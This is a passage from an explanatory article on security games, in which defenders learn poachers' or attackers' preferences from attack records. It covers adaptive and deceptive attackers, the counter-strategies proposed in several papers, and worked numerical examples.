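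The result depends on which candidate utilities the defender considers. Suppose the park with even-split records considers every utility that fits them, including those of attackers who are extremely sensitive to coverage. Under any uneven patrol, some site has coverage below one third, and some attacker who fits the records would almost always go there. The even split then has the best worst case, so the park would never change its patrol. To do better, the park has to narrow the range of reactions to coverage it considers possible, either by assumption or by trying a different patrol and observing how attackers respond.

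## What if the attacker misleads the defender or adapts?

Most of the bounds so far assume that attacks are independent choices made from fixed preferences. Attackers can violate this assumption unintentionally, by learning from the results of earlier attacks, or deliberately, by acting so that the defender infers the wrong preferences. More data can compensate for some kinds of adaptation but helps little against an attacker who is skilled at deception.

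### Attackers who react to success and failure

In *A Game of Thrones*, Kar, Fang and colleagues (2015) recruited people on Mechanical Turk to play poachers over five rounds, which took about two weeks. Players saw a map of a park with 25 cells and nine rangers. The map showed each cell's coverage, reward and penalty, and players chose one cell for a snare. In the first round, everyone faced the maximin defence, which needs no data about attackers and gives the defender the best payoff if the attack comes at the worst possible place. Each group of players was assigned a different model of attackers. After each round, the researchers refitted the model to the choices so far and switched to the best defence against it. On average, 38 people per group played all five rounds.

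Players who had succeeded in one round chose a similar cell in the next round 75% of the time, compared with 52% for players who had failed. Kar and colleagues conclude that attackers adapt to their results, but fixed differences between people could explain part of the gap. Suppose half the players always pick cells with coverage of 0.1 and return to similar cells 80% of the time, while the other half pick cells with coverage of 0.5 and return 50% of the time. Players would then return after 69% of successes and 55% of failures, even though nobody reacts to results. A cleaner test would compare players who chose the same cell in the same round, since only chance would determine which of them met a ranger.

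Their model, SHARP, extends SUQR by adding a memory of results. For each kind of cell, the defender calculates

V = (successes − failures) / (successes + failures)

for each round, and averages V over the rounds to get the cell's attractiveness, A. The attacker's utility is then

u = (1 − dA)(w₁ × perceived coverage + w₄ × distance) + (1 + dA)(w₂ × animals + w₃ × penalty)

Past success makes coverage and distance matter less and animals matter more. In one example, the utility of a cell where every attack had succeeded rises from about −0.3 to above 0.8, which roughly triples the odds of an attack there. For a kind of cell that nobody has seen yet, the defender averages V over the five most similar kinds, giving closer matches more weight. The factor d, which expresses how far the defender trusts the record, rises from ¼ after the first round to 1 after the fourth.

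The payoffs were measured by having people play against the resulting defences. In the second round with one arrangement of animals, the defender's average payoff was −0.10 with SHARP, −0.18 with the maximin defence and −5.26 with a version of SUQR that allowed for distorted perception of coverage. Every model except SHARP did significantly worse than maximin in that round. With another arrangement, the SUQR version needed all five rounds to make up its early losses. A defender with 40 or 50 recorded attacks can do much worse by fitting a model than by ignoring the data. Kar and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in the data rather than a lack of attacks, because the first defence showed players only a few levels of coverage.

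A version of SHARP that gave the record full weight from the start did better than the SUQR version but worse than the version that gave it less weight at first. Using the record and limiting its early weight both seem to have helped, although the record may also have captured fixed differences between players.

### What dependence does to the sample bounds

If attackers sometimes simply repeat themselves, a defender needs more data but can still use the same methods. Suppose an attacker repeats its last target with probability r and otherwise chooses afresh by quantal response. Its attack frequencies still settle at the quantal response probabilities, but N attacks measure them only as precisely as

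N(1 − r)/(1 + r)

independent attacks would. With r = ½, 600 attacks are worth 200.

Repetition that depends on success is worse, because it changes how often each site is attacked in the long run. In the three-site example, with coverage of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, an attacker who chooses afresh each time picks A, B and C 43%, 39% and 18% of the time. If the attacker instead repeats a successful attack with probability 0.75 and otherwise chooses afresh, the long-run shares become 35%, 42% and 22%, because attacks succeed more often where coverage is low. The log-odds of A against C fall from 0.90 to 0.45, and a defender who treats them as a measure of fixed preferences will remain wrong no matter how many attacks they observe.

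The defender can correct for this by treating the result of each attacker's previous attack as another feature. To do this, the defender has to know who made each attack and whether it succeeded, which is again easier for a company than for a park.

A defender can also mislead an attacker who learns from results. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) studies a follower that learns by trial and error and favours options whose payoff could still plausibly be high. The leader first makes one option rewarding, then changes its behaviour so that this option is no longer the follower's best. In a class of games identified in the paper, this provably earns the leader more in total than the best fixed commitment. A park could try the same thing by leaving a site unguarded until poachers favour it and then patrolling it heavily, but it would lose animals in the meantime.

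### Pretending to want something else

*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) shows how an attacker can profit from deception in a game with one guard and two targets. We can call the targets a waterhole, worth 3 to a poacher, and a forest edge, worth 1. The poacher gets nothing if caught, and the defender loses 1 from any successful attack. The poacher always plays a best response, breaking ties in the defender's favour, but may base it on false values.

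| Poacher's behaviour | Coverage the defender learns to use | Poacher's gain | Defender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| As if both sites were worth 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The poacher loses some payoff by lying while the defender is learning. When the waterhole has coverage between 0.5 and 0.75, the poacher must go to the forest edge although it would rather not, and gives up at most 1 each time. Over ten such trials it loses at most 10, which it makes up within 14 rounds by gaining an extra 0.75 per round.

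In this example, the poacher pretends to gain exactly what the defender loses. Gan and colleagues prove that in security games, steering the defender to its maximin defence is always optimal for the attacker. The defender could have calculated that defence from its own payoffs, so it gains nothing from learning. If the three sites mattered equally to the park, an attacker could act as if they were identical, and the park would learn to split its patrol evenly. The attacker would then gain 1 at site A instead of 0.2.

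Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, extend the analysis to all finite leader–follower games. They prove that an attacker can bring about a given defence and response if and only if that outcome gives the defender at least its maximin payoff, which the defender can always guarantee by switching to the maximin defence. To reach such an outcome, the attacker pretends it would answer every more ambitious defence in the way that hurts the defender most. Birmpas and colleagues show how to construct false payoffs that make this behaviour look rational.

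The attacker can also compute its best lie quickly with standard software. For each possible response, it solves a linear program to find the defence that maximises its own true utility while leaving the defender at least the maximin payoff, and then it picks the best of the results. The attacker must know the defender's payoffs, and both papers assume that it keeps up the deception forever.

### Pretending to be irrational

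A defender who uses quantal response can be misled about β even if it knows the attacker's payoffs. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2020), in *Decoding the Imitation Security Game*, give an example with one guard and two targets:

| Target attacked | Payoffs if guarded (defender, attacker) | Payoffs if unguarded (defender, attacker) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 1 | −20, 10 |
| 2 | 1, −1 | −100, 0 |

The defender always guards target 1 against a rational attacker. The attacker still attacks it, so the defender gets 10 and the attacker gets 1. If the attacker attacks at random, the defender estimates that β = 0 and moves the guard to target 2, because it can't risk losing 100. The defender's average payoff then falls to −9.5 and the attacker's rises to 4.5.

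The attacker gains nothing by misleading the defender in a zero-sum game. Deception helps only when the two sides value the targets differently. Here, the defender badly wants to protect a target that the attacker has little interest in.

To counter the lie, Nguyen and colleagues have the defender commit in advance to a defence for each range of estimated β. Against a fixed defence, the attacker's average utility never falls as β rises, so the attacker will always imitate the highest β in some range. The defender therefore has only a limited number of lies to plan for. In their simulated games, a defender who ignored deception suffered large losses, and the counter-strategy prevented much of the damage.

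In the example, the defender can guard target 1 whatever it estimates. Attacking at random then earns the attacker 0.5 instead of 1, so it has no reason to pretend. But if the attacker really is random, this policy gives the defender an average of −45. The counter-strategy therefore depends on correctly judging that the randomness is faked, which the defender can't determine from the attacks alone.

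A liar may also be one attacker among many. *Countering Attacker Data Manipulation in Security Games* (Butler, Nguyen and Sinha, 2021) models a population of honest attackers who share one β and a single rational attacker who adds false attacks to the record. The maximum likelihood estimate is the β at which the model's average utility per attack matches the record's. Under coverage of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, honest attackers with β = 1 get an average utility of 0.30. If the liar adds one attack for every five honest ones and always chooses C, the average drops to 0.19 and the estimate of β falls to about 0.12. If the liar always chooses A, the estimate rises to about 1.3, and the liar can also produce any estimate between these two.

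This range doesn't shrink as the record grows, as long as the liar keeps contributing the same share of attacks. The defender can only work backwards from its estimate. For each possible true β, it works out which estimate the liar would most like to produce, and it keeps the values of β for which that matches the estimate it has. Butler and colleagues prove that these values form an interval, and the defender then plans for the worst case within it. In their simulations, this gave the defender a significantly higher payoff and the liar a lower one, even when the interval was wide.

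Their defender needs to know the attackers' payoffs and the liar's share of attacks. It also assumes the liar expects a naive defender, so a liar who anticipated the correction could choose a different lie. In *The Art of Manipulation*, Nguyen and Sinha (2022) consider an attacker who plans its deception over many rounds of learning and patrolling.

### Committing to an answer for every lie

An attacker can gain from deception because the defender always plays the best defence against what it has learned. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) shows that a small departure from this rule can be enough to stop the deception. In one example, a poacher's values for two areas depend on black-market prices. In some periods area 1 is worth 3 and area 2 is worth ⅓, and in others both are worth 1. The poacher always loses 1 if caught. The defender gets 1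 for a capture in area 1, 0.99 for a capture in area 2, and −1 if the poacher escapes.

If the defender assumes that the poacher's behaviour reflects its true values, it uses coverage of ¾ and ¼ in the first kind of period and an even split in the second. A poacher with unequal values then does better by imitating one with equal values, because it gains 1 from attacking area 1 instead of 0. The defender can prevent this by shifting the even split very slightly towards area 1. A poacher with equal values now attacks area 2, so an imitator has to do the same, for an expected gain of −⅓, and does better by behaving honestly. (The paper gives −1, but its payoff table implies −⅓.) The shift lowers the defender's payoff by only 0.005 in the periods when values are equal. If both kinds of period are equally common, the defender averages 0.2475, compared with 0 from the best single defence for all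 periods.

The adjustment has to depend on what the defender has learned. In the game with the waterhole and the forest edge, covering the waterhole at 0.5 and the forest edge at 0.49 defeats the lie, because the imitator must attack the forest edge, where he gains about 0.5. But if the defender also reduced coverage of the forest edge by 0.01 against an honest poacher, coverage would be 0.75 at the waterhole and 0.24 at the forest edge. The honest poacher would switch to the forest edge and succeed 76% of the time.

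Finding the best policy for every possible lie is computationally hard in general games, and even approximating it reasonably well can be infeasible when there are many attacker types. For security games with a finite list of types, the earlier paper by Gan and colleagues gives an efficient algorithm. In its simulations, the defender lost very little by ignoring deception when the possible types were drawn at random. The loss became large when the list always included an attacker who gains whatever the defender loses, because every other type could then imitate that one. The optimal policy recovered much of this loss, and sometimes nearly all of it. A defender who can rule out that type using other evidence, such as knowledge of what poachers can sell, has much less to fear from deception.

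### Reacting slowly

An attacker who lies gives something up now to influence the defender later. If it discounts the future, the defender can make lying less attractive by waiting. In the model of *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, each round's payoff is between 0 and 1, and the attacker has a discount factor of γ. If the defender doesn't use any attack until D rounds afterwards, everything the attacker could gain by misleading it is worth at most

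γ^D / (1 − γ)

The attacker will therefore never choose a target that is worse than its best option by more than this amount. To keep the amount below 0.05, the defender has to wait 51 rounds if γ = 0.9 and 757 rounds if γ = 0.99, which is more than 14 years if rounds are weekly. The discount factor can also represent the chance that an attacker will still be active next round, so delay works best against attackers who are likely to leave soon.

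The defender also needs a learning method that tolerates small lies. The paper's algorithm, Clinch, relies on the fact that in security games, if the attacker's best response to a defence is some target, the best defence gives that target at least as much coverage. Suppose the defender splits the patrol evenly among the three sites and the attacker goes to A. The minimum for A is then 0.33. The defender spreads the remaining coverage evenly across all three sites, which gives 0.56, 0.22 and 0.22, and the attacker goes to B, so the minimum for B is 0.22. In the next trial, at 0.48, 0.37 and 0.15, the attacker goes to A, which raises its minimum to 0.48. The minimums climb towards 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Each unit of coverage lowers a site's value to the attacker by at least 2, so a lie that lowers the attacker's payoff by at most 0.05 can distort any minimum by at most 0.025, and the defender subtracts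 that amount to be safe.

Clinch needs a number of attacks roughly proportional to the number of targets, n, while the best earlier method needed n³. Over T rounds, the defender's total loss compared with the best defence is at most of order

n(ln T + 1/(1 − γ))

apart from logarithmic factors. The attacker's patience adds a fixed cost instead of multiplying the whole loss. But every response has to be nearly the attacker's best, so Clinch would fail against an honest quantal responder with β = 1, who often makes larger mistakes.

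Delay also conflicts with Kar and colleagues' findings. If attackers change their behaviour after each success or failure, a defender who waits 51 rounds may be planning for outdated behaviour. Such changes probably threaten a park more than deception does, because its poachers are many and each has little influence on the data. A company facing one persistent, well-funded group has more reason to wait, although such a group is also likely to be patient.

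### Can the records expose a liar?

A defender can at least use Afriat's test, originally for shoppers' purchases, to check whether the recorded choices fit any utility function at all. Suppose that in period t a poacher divides its effort among the sites as y_t, that p_t lists the risk per unit of effort at each site, and that the poacher accepts only a certain total risk. Some utility function that rises with effort explains the record if and only if there are numbers u_t and positive numbers λ_t such that, for every pair of periods s and t,

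u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t p_t · (y_s − y_t)

Here u_t is the utility of the poacher's choice in period t, and λ_t is the value of being able to take a little more risk. Suppose the poacher puts two units of effort into A in period 1, when the risks at A and B are 2 and 1, and two units into B in period 2, when the risks are 1 and 2. The poacher accepts a total risk of 4 each time, although the other plan would have carried a risk of only 2. The two inequalities then require u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂, which is impossible because λ₁ and λ₂ are positive.

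A similar test works for attackers who pick one target. If an attacker chooses A over B, and the defender then lowers coverage at A and raises it at B, a best-responding attacker won't switch to B. But an honest attacker who makes mistakes sometimes will. With β = 1, if coverage of A, B and a third target changes from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, an honest attacker will attack A and then B about 13% of the time. A single reversal therefore doesn't prove deception, and the defender has to check whether reversals are more frequent than its estimate of β predicts.

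Even a perfect consistency test would miss the lies described above, because an attacker who imitates another type behaves exactly as an honest attacker of that type would. A failed test more likely means that the attacker's preferences have changed, that the record mixes several attackers, or that the attacker is careless.

An attacker can also use such tests to hide its preferences. Vikram Krishnamurthy and Kunal Pattanayak have studied this for a radar whose opponent tries to infer its utility function from its responses. The opponent looks for utility functions that satisfy inequalities like Afriat's. The radar deliberately chooses slightly inferior responses, so that its true utility function satisfies them only narrowly and the opponent reconstructs it badly. The more the radar hides its utility function, the more performance it gives up.

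How much an attacker loses by misleading the defender depends on the defence it faces. Under coverage of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, an attacker who always picks A gains 0.5 per attack. It can hide its preference for A over B by attacking each equally often, which lowers its average gain only to 0.45. Hiding its dislike of C as well, by attacking all three sites equally often, would lower the average to 0.17. The defender can increase the attacker's loss by trying defences under which the sites differ greatly in value. If the patrol were always at A, an attacker who wanted to seem to prefer A to B would give up 2 per attack. The opposite advice applies to an honest and fairly rational attacker, whose preferences are easiest to measure when the options are nearly tied.
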